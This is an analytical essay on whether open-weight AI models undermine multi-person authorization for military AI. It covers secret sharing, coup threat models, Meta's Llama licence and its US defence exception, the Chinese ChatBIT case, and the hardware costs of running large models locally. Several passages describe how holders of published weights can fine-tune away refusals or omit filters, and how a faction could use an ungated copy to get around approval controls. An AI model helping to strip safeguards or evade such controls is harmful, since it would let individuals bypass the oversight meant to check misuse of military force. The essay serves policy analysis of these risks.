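# Open-weight AI models in military use and the limits of multi-person authorization

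## Open weights, approval by quorum, and the argument that connects them

Multi-person authorization blocks an action until two or more designated people approve it. The United States applies a form of it to anyone who works on a nuclear weapon, and companies apply it to payments. In 2025 researchers proposed it for military artificial intelligence, so that no single officer or leader could turn a powerful AI system against their own country. Open-weight models complicate the proposal because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers without approval. An officer who cannot get the required approvals for the government's system might download a comparable model instead, and it is unclear what the approval requirement would then prevent.

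### What it means to publish a model's weights

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the program and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, so the file ends up containing whatever the model has learned. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

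Most people use a model as a service. The weights stay on servers that the developer runs or has agreed to, and users send requests over the network. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can log or refuse it, close the user's account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. A model offered this way is closed, even if customers can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) through the developer's interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It is not necessarily open source, since most open-weight releases leave out the training code and data, and some carry restrictive licences.

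Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without further contact with the developer, even on a machine with no internet connection. This benefits anyone with sensitive data, and Bengio and colleagues also credit open weights with letting poorer institutions build on work they could never have afforded and letting outsiders look for flaws. It also removes the developer's means of control. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and surround them with filters, but a person who holds the weights can leave the filters out, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, without anyone elsewhere seeing it happen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless material.

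Two disputes over contracts with the Pentagon (the US Department of War, called the Department of Defense until September 2025) show what leverage a closed developer has. OpenAI's national security chief defended the company's deal by saying that it allowed access only through the cloud. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports her reasoning that an autonomous weapon has to run its model on board, which rules out a cloud-only model. Such a model could still help an officer plan an operation. Anthropic went further and rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion of a prominent US technology firm.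 Both companies could bargain because they still controlled access to models the Pentagon needed. A developer that has already published its weights can refuse support or future models, but it cannot withhold the published model.

The developer also cannot take the model back. Özcan and colleagues say that such models "come with no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already downloaded the file has a complete working copy and can post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

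Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked, and a stolen copy would be just as hard to recall. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

### Gates and quorums

An authorization gate is a technical or procedural step that blocks an action until the required people approve it, and the quorum is the minimum number of approvals needed. Suppose an armed force requires approval from any three of five named officials before an AI system may direct more than fifty drones at once. A commander submits the order. Each official reads it and, if satisfied, signs it with a personal cryptographic key. The control software holds the order until it has three valid signatures, then passes it to the drones. Two conspirators among the five cannot get an order through on their own. If two of the five are dead or out of contact, the remaining three can still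 approve an order, and any three can stop one by declining to sign.

Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* explains why three of five is a natural choice. His method splits a secret, such as a cryptographic key, into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing. For a quorum of three, the secret is a number *s* in the curve *q*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *a* and *b* are random and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The five officials receive *q*(1), *q*(2), *q*(3), *q*(4) and *q*(5). Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three officials can reconstruct it and compute *q*(0) = *s*. Any two points are consistent with every possible *s*, so two officials together learn nothing. Setting *n* = 2*k* − 1, which gives five when *k* is three, lets the group recover the key after losing two pieces and prevents an enemy who steals two from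 recovering it.

Shamir's own example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a full copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy. Requiring all of them to cooperate on each cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require three signatures, and each executive carries a card with one piece of the key.

Dividing a key among officials works only if there is a secret to protect. Five officials could divide the key that decrypts a closed model's weights so that no two of them could start the model. Published weights need no key, so the officials would have nothing to divide. The key that releases the drones can stay secret even if anyone can run the model, so it matters a great deal which of the two keys the officials hold.

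Computer security staff use gates of this kind every day. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces an entry from the US government's catalogue of security controls, describes a mechanism that requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive command before it runs. It cites insider threats as the reason and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to weigh the risk where public safety needs an immediate response, a situation armed forces will often face.

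The familiar military precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, calls for at least two cleared people whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Both must know the task well enough to spot an incorrect or unauthorised act. The rule is partly physical in missile silos, where launching requires two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Coded locks called permissive action links add a separate barrier against arming a weapon without the code.

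The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a limited precedent because it governs the people who handle the weapons, not the decision to use them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the President is the sole authority for employing US nuclear weapons. The rule therefore guards against a rogue crew member but does not check the President. A quorum meant to stop a head of state from misusing military AI would have to do something the nuclear rule was not designed to do.

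### Why anyone proposes a quorum for military AI

The fullest case comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the observation that even dictators need people to drive the tanks and staff the ministries, and the chance that those people will refuse has long been an important check on power. AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove that check if they obeyed one person. This would matter even if an army were only partly automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the models they use internally, raises the same worry that a small group with highly advanced AI might not need the many human conspirators a traditional coup requires.

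A quorum would deliberately reintroduce some of the people whose cooperation automation had made unnecessary. Forethought applies the idea in two places, which differ in what the approvers control.

For command over weapons, the proposed principle is that no individual should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. An armed force could put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Or it could let a large group of weapons act as a single force but require several people to approve its orders. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might have the power to veto unlawful orders.

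The other is access to models. AI developers often have internal versions with few or no safeguards, which will help with almost anything. Forethought suggests that staff should reach these versions only through interfaces that log and monitor their use, or only with permission from several parties, and that these limits should apply even to senior executives. It admits that the proposal has a weakness, because technical staff fine-tune models all the time for research, and any such run could produce a model that no longer follows its original rules.

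Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar present all of these rules as preliminary and have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. They acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they had the means but would not dismantle a working system to get them. That seems right about some plotters and plainly wrong about others, so the value of any quorum depends partly on how many plotters are opportunists.

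Legislation in Washington has not gone as far as the three-of-five gate, which remains a proposal. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the US Senate on 2 June 2026, lists "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems. Before any such application goes into operation, a senior official, no lower than an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to find in writing that it meets requirements for testing, legal review and record-keeping. One official's approval is therefore enough, and it is required only before deployment, not for each order later given through the system. The draft defence authorization act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on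 10 June would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them, but the provisions Liang describes do not require several people to approve an order.

### The argument that open weights defeat the quorum

The objection to such schemes needs five premises.

1. Capable weights are public, and licences do not physically restrain anyone from using them.
2. A military unit can run these models, and adapt them to its own work, on hardware it can get.
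3. The models are good enough for the tasks that the gate was meant to restrict.
4. The gate's protection depends on restricting access to the model.
5. A faction, meaning a group inside the state or its armed forces that acts without lawful authority, gains from an ungated copy: one running where no authorization gate applies to its use.

The conclusion that open-weight releases defeat the quorum depends on every premise. If a premise held only for certain tasks or plotters, one could still conclude that these releases weaken a quorum.

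Premise 1 looks the strongest. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and a licence has no effect on whether they run. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's Llama models in the research model ChatBIT, despite an explicit prohibition in the licence. A licence can still influence a contractor with assets and a reputation to lose, but a group planning a coup is presumably willing to breach a contract.

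The claim about hardware looks strong for small models and less certain for the largest. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others, so what a single workstation can do with the smallest is little guide to what a unit would need for the largest. Adapting a model also takes suitable data and someone who knows how to do it.

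Whether open-weight models are good enough is contested, and the answer depends on the task and the date. Summarising intercepted messages takes much less ability than finding unknown flaws in a well-defended network. The best closed models have tended to stay ahead of the best open ones, so a faction with a downloaded model may face a government with a better one. That lag matters most where the two sides compete directly, as in cyber operations, and hardly at all for tasks that last year's models already did well. Much of Forethought's case rests on abilities beyond those of human experts, and for those the size of the lag could decide whether open models are good enough.

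The sharpest disagreement is over premise 4. Armed forces can require approval for actions instead of for use of the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes an architecture for keeping military AI under state control. Its rules forbid a model's output from directly triggering the use of force and automatically send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to higher review. In a force built that way, the quorum stands between the decision and the effector, which is anything that turns a decision into an effect in the world, such as a drone, a network account or a body of troops. A plotter who downloaded an excellent model would have a better plan but would still lack the signatures needed to release the drones. The reply is that some effectors require no approval. An ordinary internet connection can carry a cyberattack, and anyone can buy small drones in a shop.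 Moreover, one of Forethought's own proposals, multi-party permission for models without safeguards, applies only to the model. If a comparable model is free to download, that permission restricts access only to capabilities the public model lacks.

Premise 5 is more plausible for some factions than for others. A colonel plotting in secret can use a downloaded model for staff work without the risk that it will report the plot. A head of state who can replace the approvers with friendlier ones has much less need for such a model. Loyal officers, courts and journalists can also use the same public models. Forethought, which proposed the quorum, counts exclusive access to powerful AI among its three main causes of coup risk and would prefer general-purpose strategic abilities to be made public wherever that is safe. It therefore sees some of the openness that is supposed to defeat the quorum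 as a protection against coups.

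## What a licence controls after weights are published

A licence gives people permission to use a model, but once the weights are public it has little effect on who has a copy. Two episodes involving Llama, the model family from Facebook's parent company Meta, became public within four days of each other in November 2024. Meta let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for work that its terms prohibited, and Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama without permission. Meta approved of the first use and objected to the second, but it could not have kept the weights from either group.

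### The military ban in Llama's terms

Meta released the first model in the series, LLaMA, in February 2023. Its *LLaMA License Agreement* barred use for "military purposes" and for surveillance. At that stage Meta also tried to control who received the weights by requiring researchers at universities, government agencies and charities to apply for them and accept non-commercial terms. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta began taking applications on 24 February, and a week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that Meta eventually gave up as copies kept spreading and people began to contest the requests.

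Meta made the Llama 2 weights broadly available, including to businesses, and relied on terms of use to restrict what people did with them. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) dates the model to 18 July 2023. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits activities that risk death or bodily harm, listing first "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and, in the same entry, anything subject to the main US regulations on arms exports. Other entries prohibit weapons development, malware and the operation of critical infrastructure. Users agree not to engage in these uses or allow others to do so.

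Nothing in the weights file enforces the licence. Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model, or what the model produces, unless they send it to Meta or publish it, according to the company's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. By contrast, OpenAI could ban the account behind a political committee's chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, as Henderson and Lemley recount.

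### The exception of 4 November 2024

By August 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 350 million times. On 4 November, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and to the private companies supporting them. He named no defence agency but listed 14 companies. Four were defence contractors or defence technology firms (Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin and Palantir), and three were consultancies (Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte). The other seven sell computing, data or AI services (Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Scale AI and Snowflake).

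Most of the uses Clegg described were ordinary office or workshop tasks. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for national security missions such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, which was much closer to what the ban was about.

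Lockheed Martin (2024) published its own account the same day. Its engineers had put Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool for processing large amounts of data on the company's own premises, and more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool. The integration had therefore begun before the public announcement, but Lockheed Martin did not necessarily break the terms. Meta may have agreed privately, since it now invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses case by case. It is also debatable whether office software at an arms manufacturer counts as a military application.

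Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described the change as an approval by Meta, while the Deccan Herald called it an exception to the acceptable use policy. Both descriptions fit, because Meta kept the ban for everyone else. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a model released in 2025, still prohibits military use and does not mention the American exception, so someone who read only the policy would conclude that the US Army may not use Llama.

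Meta then extended the exception to other governments. At the time of the November announcement, a spokesperson said Meta would also share the technology with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, dates their access to late 2024 and adds France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union to the list. Kaplan also wrote that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. Galvin (2025) reported the second extension on 23 September 2025. According to The Sun Malaysia, the extension came a day after the US government approved Llama for its own federal agencies.

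Meta's list resembles an export-control list in that the company admits countries one at a time. Unlike an export control, which tries to stop goods from reaching countries left off the list, it does not keep the weights from those countries. Brazil's defence ministry, which is not on Meta's list, could download the same weights as Germany's ministry.

The exception made military work with Llama easier for contractors. A lawyer at Lockheed Martin who read the acceptable use policy in 2023 would have had good reason to object to a military product built on Llama. Explicit permission removed that objection and allowed companies to do the integration work openly. Clegg described Amazon and Microsoft hosting Llama on secure cloud services for sensitive government data, and IBM bringing it into national security agencies' own data centres. Meta could also help. Kaplan mentions a pilot project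 with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command on using AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. Meta later pointed to SOFChat, which brought Llama to US special operations forces, and to a model from EdgeRunner AI that runs on consumer-grade laptops. A large organisation often needs this kind of work before it can make much use of a file of weights.

The exception did not change who could get the weights. Meta gave the Pentagon no file or key that the public lacked. A military officer could have downloaded Llama 2 in July 2023, more than a year before Meta said the Pentagon could use it.

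### What the ChatBIT paper reported

In the Chinese case, the researchers had the weights but not permission. In June 2024, Zhang, Li and colleagues described a model called ChatBIT in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a paper in a Chinese defence technology journal. The paper is about open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public material and is unrelated to open-source software. They argued that general-purpose models invented too many facts to be reliable for this work, so they fine-tuned one for military questions and answers.

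The paper attracted little attention abroad until 1 November, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They reported that six researchers from three institutions wrote the paper, and that two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The paper lists four affiliations: two institutes of the academy, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

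Sources also disagree about which model the team started from. Pomfret and Pang say it was Llama 2 13B (13 billion weights), which they date to February 2023. But Llama 2 did not come out until that July, and Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B as the base, so the team probably used the original model. Both models came with a ban on military use, the original in its licence and Llama 2 in its policy. If the team used the original, the case is slightly stronger evidence against relying on licences to control models, because Meta had tried to vet everyone who received that one.

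To adapt the model, the team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that this was "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. That was a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT had learned much. But the trillions of tokens go into a model's initial training, which Meta had already paid for, and fine-tuning needs far fewer. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes another chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations, at a training cost of around $300.

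Zhang and colleagues also used Vicuna as the comparison model when they evaluated ChatBIT. They scored both models' answers to military questions with BLEU and ROUGE, automatic metrics that measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE, on scales that normally run to 100. These gains are small, and fine-tuning on military dialogues can produce part of them by teaching a model the expected phrasing. The scores do not measure whether an intelligence officer would reach better conclusions with ChatBIT than without it.

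*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), which the Jamestown Foundation published on the same day as the Reuters story, includes two of the test questions. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered wrongly. When asked to explain two measures used to assess weapons systems, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer and Vicuna a superficial one. Cheung takes the results as a sign that ChatBIT is a powerful model. They seem to be weak evidence for that, since an officer with a search engine could have answered the first question.

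### Where the 90% figure comes from

Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters that ChatBIT outperformed "some other AI models that were roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then among OpenAI's best models. The 90% figure described those other models, but many readers came to believe it described ChatBIT. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* made the same mistake in its headline, which put ChatBIT at around 90% of the performance of OpenAI's model.

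The figure of roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance was wrong even for ChatBIT's rivals. The only rival in the published comparison was Vicuna-13B, which Cheung likewise credits with that figure. But LMSYS, the group that built Vicuna, had claimed more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. LMSYS used GPT-4 only to judge the answers, and called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". This rough comparison with ChatGPT was later misreported as one with GPT-4, and some outlets then applied the number to ChatBIT. Beating Vicuna by a few points of word overlap on military questions is no evidence that ChatBIT came anywhere near GPT-4.

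Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service. The paper listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in future. Mobile World Live quoted Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who called ChatBIT a simple question-and-answer bot and saw nothing in the paper to suggest that it would be very useful to a military. Miller appears to be right about this model, but the licence would have been no better at preventing military use of a more capable one.

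ChatBIT was not the only case. Cheung describes research at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, that used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, the combination raised jamming-strategy scores by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops. These were also studies, and a simulated gain may not hold against a real radar. But they show that several Chinese defence institutions were not deterred by Meta's ban and published the results under their own names.

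### Meta's response, and the order of events

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also argued that a single, outdated version of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and releasing its own open models. Three days after the story appeared, Clegg announced that Meta would permit American contractors to do broadly the same kind of work.

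The dates do not establish that Meta opened Llama to the Pentagon because the Reuters report embarrassed it. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), held on 30 October, two days before Reuters published, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government". Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a couple of days. Lockheed Martin's 40,000 users likewise suggest that the work began before the report.

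The call is weaker evidence than it first appears, since Zuckerberg did not mention defence and Meta may already have known that Reuters was working on the story. Reuters may still have influenced how Meta presented the announcement. In a newspaper report carried by the Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the company said that executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI and that the ChatBIT story had heightened those fears. Clegg's post argued at length that American open models served national security, as one would expect from a company with that worry.

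### Who can be held to a licence

An ordinary open-source software licence works through copyright. The owner lets people copy the code on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses that permission. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for AI models, because weights are probably not copyrightable. Weights are numbers that make a program function, and copyright does not protect purely functional things. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, likewise places weights outside the familiar categories of intellectual property, because they are neither expressive works nor discrete inventions. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the developer cannot threaten to withdraw permission to copy them.

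That leaves contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the contract. Researchers regularly upload models again under different licences, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never have accepted Meta's terms. Even if they did accept them, a US court might hold that federal copyright law overrides the contract, because Meta was using the contract to create a private copyright in something Congress had left unprotected. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive this challenge than bans on building competing products, because they protect the public and do more than restrict copying. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms, despite clear evidence of misuse.

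A contractor such as Lockheed Martin is nevertheless likely to comply. It has dealt with Meta directly, so it would struggle to deny knowing the terms, and it has assets that a court could reach. It also wants Meta's cooperation on the next project and would rather not have to explain a licensing dispute to its government customer. Meta could have used this leverage to support a quorum, for instance by permitting lethal uses only in systems that required several officials to approve each order. Clegg's announcement contained no such condition and left governments responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Such a condition would have affected only companies that wanted Meta's approval, but those companies build much of the software that armed forces officially use.

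The licence is close to useless against a foreign army. Meta would first have to discover the use, and ChatBIT became known only because its makers published a paper. Meta would then have to sue an arm of the Chinese state, in China or in an American court, where foreign states generally have immunity. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers" and wants stronger oversight. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for a bill extending export controls to American AI. Such a law might prevent the publication of future weights, which no licence can do, but it could not retrieve the Llama weights already published. Removing Llama would not deprive the PLA of open models either, because it has since bought systems built on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

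*ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, suggests working with developers on technical safeguards. It cites Llama Guard, a separate model that checks Llama's output for harmful content. Llama Guard can help a company that wants to run Llama responsibly, but anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, as they can other filters.

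A faction planning a coup would have even less to fear from Meta. If its members were US officers, Meta's exception might well cover their unit's ordinary use of Llama. Only their purpose would break the terms, which also prohibit violence and other crimes, and Meta would have no way of knowing that purpose. A lawsuit also takes months or years, while a coup may be over in a day, and plotters who won might control the courts.

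A licence could still affect such a group through the firms the group relied on. Plotters who needed a contractor to fine-tune a model would have to tell its staff something about the work, and the licence terms would give those staff another reason to refuse. If the plotters ran Llama on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the provider could close their account. That would restrain them, but the provider could do so even if Llama had no licence, because it controls the machines. Plotters with their own machines and engineers would need neither the contractor nor the cloud provider.

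Neither case from 2024 involved plotters of this kind. The American contractors worked for their government with Meta's consent, and the ChatBIT team included members of official military institutes and published its work. Nobody in either case is known to have used Llama to bypass an approval their own superiors required. The cases are good evidence that a licence cannot keep published weights from an institution that wants them, but not that a faction has used an ungated copy to defeat a quorum, or that the models of that time would have been good enough to help it do so.

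## What a unit needs to run and adapt its own model

A unit that wants to run a model without contractors or cloud providers needs hardware powerful enough for the model and someone who can make the model useful. An ordinary laptop can run a small model. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 need anything from a set of linked desktop computers to a server costing about half a million dollars, and running thousands of AI agents takes a data centre. Whether "any unit" can run a capable model therefore depends on what the unit wants to do with it.

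### How much memory the weights need

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, usually the memory attached to a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. The space they need depends on how many weights there are, which developers call the number of parameters, and on how many binary digits, or bits, each one takes up:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

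Developers traditionally store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. At that precision, a model with 13 billion parameters, the size of the one behind ChatBIT, needs 26 gigabytes (GB) for its weights. Rounding every weight to 4 bits reduces this to 6.5 GB, usually with a small loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, a 20-billion-parameter model needs 10 GB and a trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB.

The machine needs some memory beyond this. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This working memory grows with the length of the text, and each additional user needs a separate share.

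OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 fit the rule well. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*, gpt-oss-20b runs on a home computer with 16 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU with 80 GB. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-20b needs about 10 GB for its weights and gpt-oss-120b about 60 GB.

A laptop is also fast enough for one person. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so even the Air generates text several times faster than most people read. On an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, the model produced 262 tokens a second, more than the 155 that users of OpenAI's closed GPT-5 got over the internet.

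### The largest models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the other open-weight models on all but one of the public tests in a comparison that Amazon (2026) published on 1 December. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) describes how engineers from a benchmarking project at the research institute imec tried to run the earlier Kimi K3, whose weights also take up about 1,400 GB. A server with eight B200s, a recent data-centre GPU, has about 1,500 GB of memory, which left too little working memory once the weights were loaded. The engineers had to use eight of the larger B300s, which cost roughly 20% more.

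Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, is smaller, with 1.1 trillion parameters. Its Hugging Face page, Amazon's *Ergo*, lists a 4-bit format, for which the rule gives 550 GB. Gupta's *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* lists the smallest official file at 626 GB. Real files tend to be larger than the rule predicts because developers often keep some of the weights at higher precision. The guides for running Ergo start at a server with eight B200s or eight of the older H200 GPUs, and Gupta puts the price of such a server at $400,000 to $500,000. It draws between 10 and 15 kilowatts at full load, about as much as ten American homes use on average. A field generator can supply that, but the unit also has to get rid of the heat.

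A unit could also use cheaper, slower hardware, because Ergo divides its weights into blocks and uses only some of them, 55 billion parameters' worth, to produce each token. The machine needs just as much memory, since the next token may call for different blocks, but it has much less to read and calculate. In October the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) was promoting a cluster of eight DGX Spark desktop computers for what it calls frontier-class models. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026), a hobbyist's post, reports Ergo running on eight desktop units of this kind, each with 128 GB, only days after its release. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubt about how easily people could run Ergo on their own machines at first, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips, but that obstacle does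 not seem to have lasted long.

The post's estimate of $24,000 for the eight units uses an outdated price, so the true cost is probably higher, though still a small fraction of the price of a server. The units are slower than a server because each reads its memory at around 270 GB a second, compared with about 8,000 for a single B200, and the eight have to pass intermediate results to each other over network cables.

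The table uses makers' power ratings and rough prices for a complete machine.

| Model | Weights | Machine | Price | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, 4 bits | 6.5 GB | Ordinary laptop | About $1,000 | Under 100 watts |
| 20 billion, 4 bits | 10 GB | Laptop with 16 GB or more | $1,000–1,500 | Under 100 watts |
| 13 billion, 16 bits | 26 GB | Workstation with a 32 GB graphics card | $4,000–6,000 | Under 1 kilowatt |
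| 1 trillion, 4 bits | 500 GB | Eight linked desktop units | Tens of thousands of dollars | About 2 kilowatts |
| 1 trillion, 4 bits | 500 GB | Server with eight H200s or B200s | $400,000–500,000 | 10–15 kilowatts |
| 2.8 trillion, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | Server with eight B300s | $480,000–600,000 | About 15 kilowatts |

Which of the models in the table a unit can run affects what the unit can do. The aistack engineers tested several models on 64 real programming tasks. One small enough for a single GPU solved about a third of them. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on eight B200s, each solved 40, or about 63%. Kimi K3 solved 86%, but the tasks come from a public benchmark, and aistack warns that K3's training data may have included them.

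### A few users or thousands of agents

One machine can serve a few people from the same copy of a model in little more time than it takes to serve one. To produce each token, the machine has to read the weights it is using from memory, which takes up much of the time. If several people have requests waiting, it can read a block of weights once and apply it to all the requests. According to aistack, one person working alone leaves most of a server's capacity unused.

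Memory and processing speed limit how many agents a server can run at once. The server with eight B300s ran 16 Kimi K3 agents simultaneously, each working on a programming task. The median task took 38 minutes, roughly eight times as long as with Anthropic's commercial Claude Code service. Together the 16 agents could finish about 25 tasks an hour, which could be valuable to a headquarters staff. At 16 agents per server, running a thousand at once would take 63 servers, which would cost $30 million to $38 million and draw close to a megawatt. Better software might reduce these requirements several-fold, and an operator who could wait could queue the work, but work on this scale would still require a data centre with a power contract and technicians.

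Laptops reach their limit much sooner. FitzGerald and colleagues price several ways of using a cloud model, the most expensive being a monitor that checks new data every minute, day and night, for $14,454 a year. They point out that a local model adds no charge per use. But each check involves reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,500. At the speeds they measured, a MacBook Air would take about 93 seconds, too long to finish before the next check is due, while the RTX 5090 would take about seven. An agent that searches documents or writes code over some 15 steps would need about 45 minutes on the Air, and the researchers assume that each user orders 25 of these tasks a day. Reusing text that has already been processed would shorten that, but one laptop cannot support many busy agents.

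Renting hardware avoids the purchase price but is usually still expensive. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a company that paid $13,200 a month for four H200s, twice its previous bill for Claude. Gupta likewise cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using it through Amazon's cloud. One reason is that a server's owner has to buy enough capacity for the busiest hour and pays for it even when it is idle. For companies' internal developer tools, aistack cites average use of only 15 to 22%.

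These comparisons matter to a business choosing a supplier but would hardly deter plotters, who would be paying for secrecy. At the rate Downing reports, the eight H200s that Ergo needs would cost about $26,400 a month, which a small conspiracy with a wealthy backer could easily afford. The expense becomes a serious barrier in the kind of coup that Forethought fears, where AI replaces soldiers and officials, because doing the work of a ministry would take far more than 16 sessions.

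### EdgeRunner 20B

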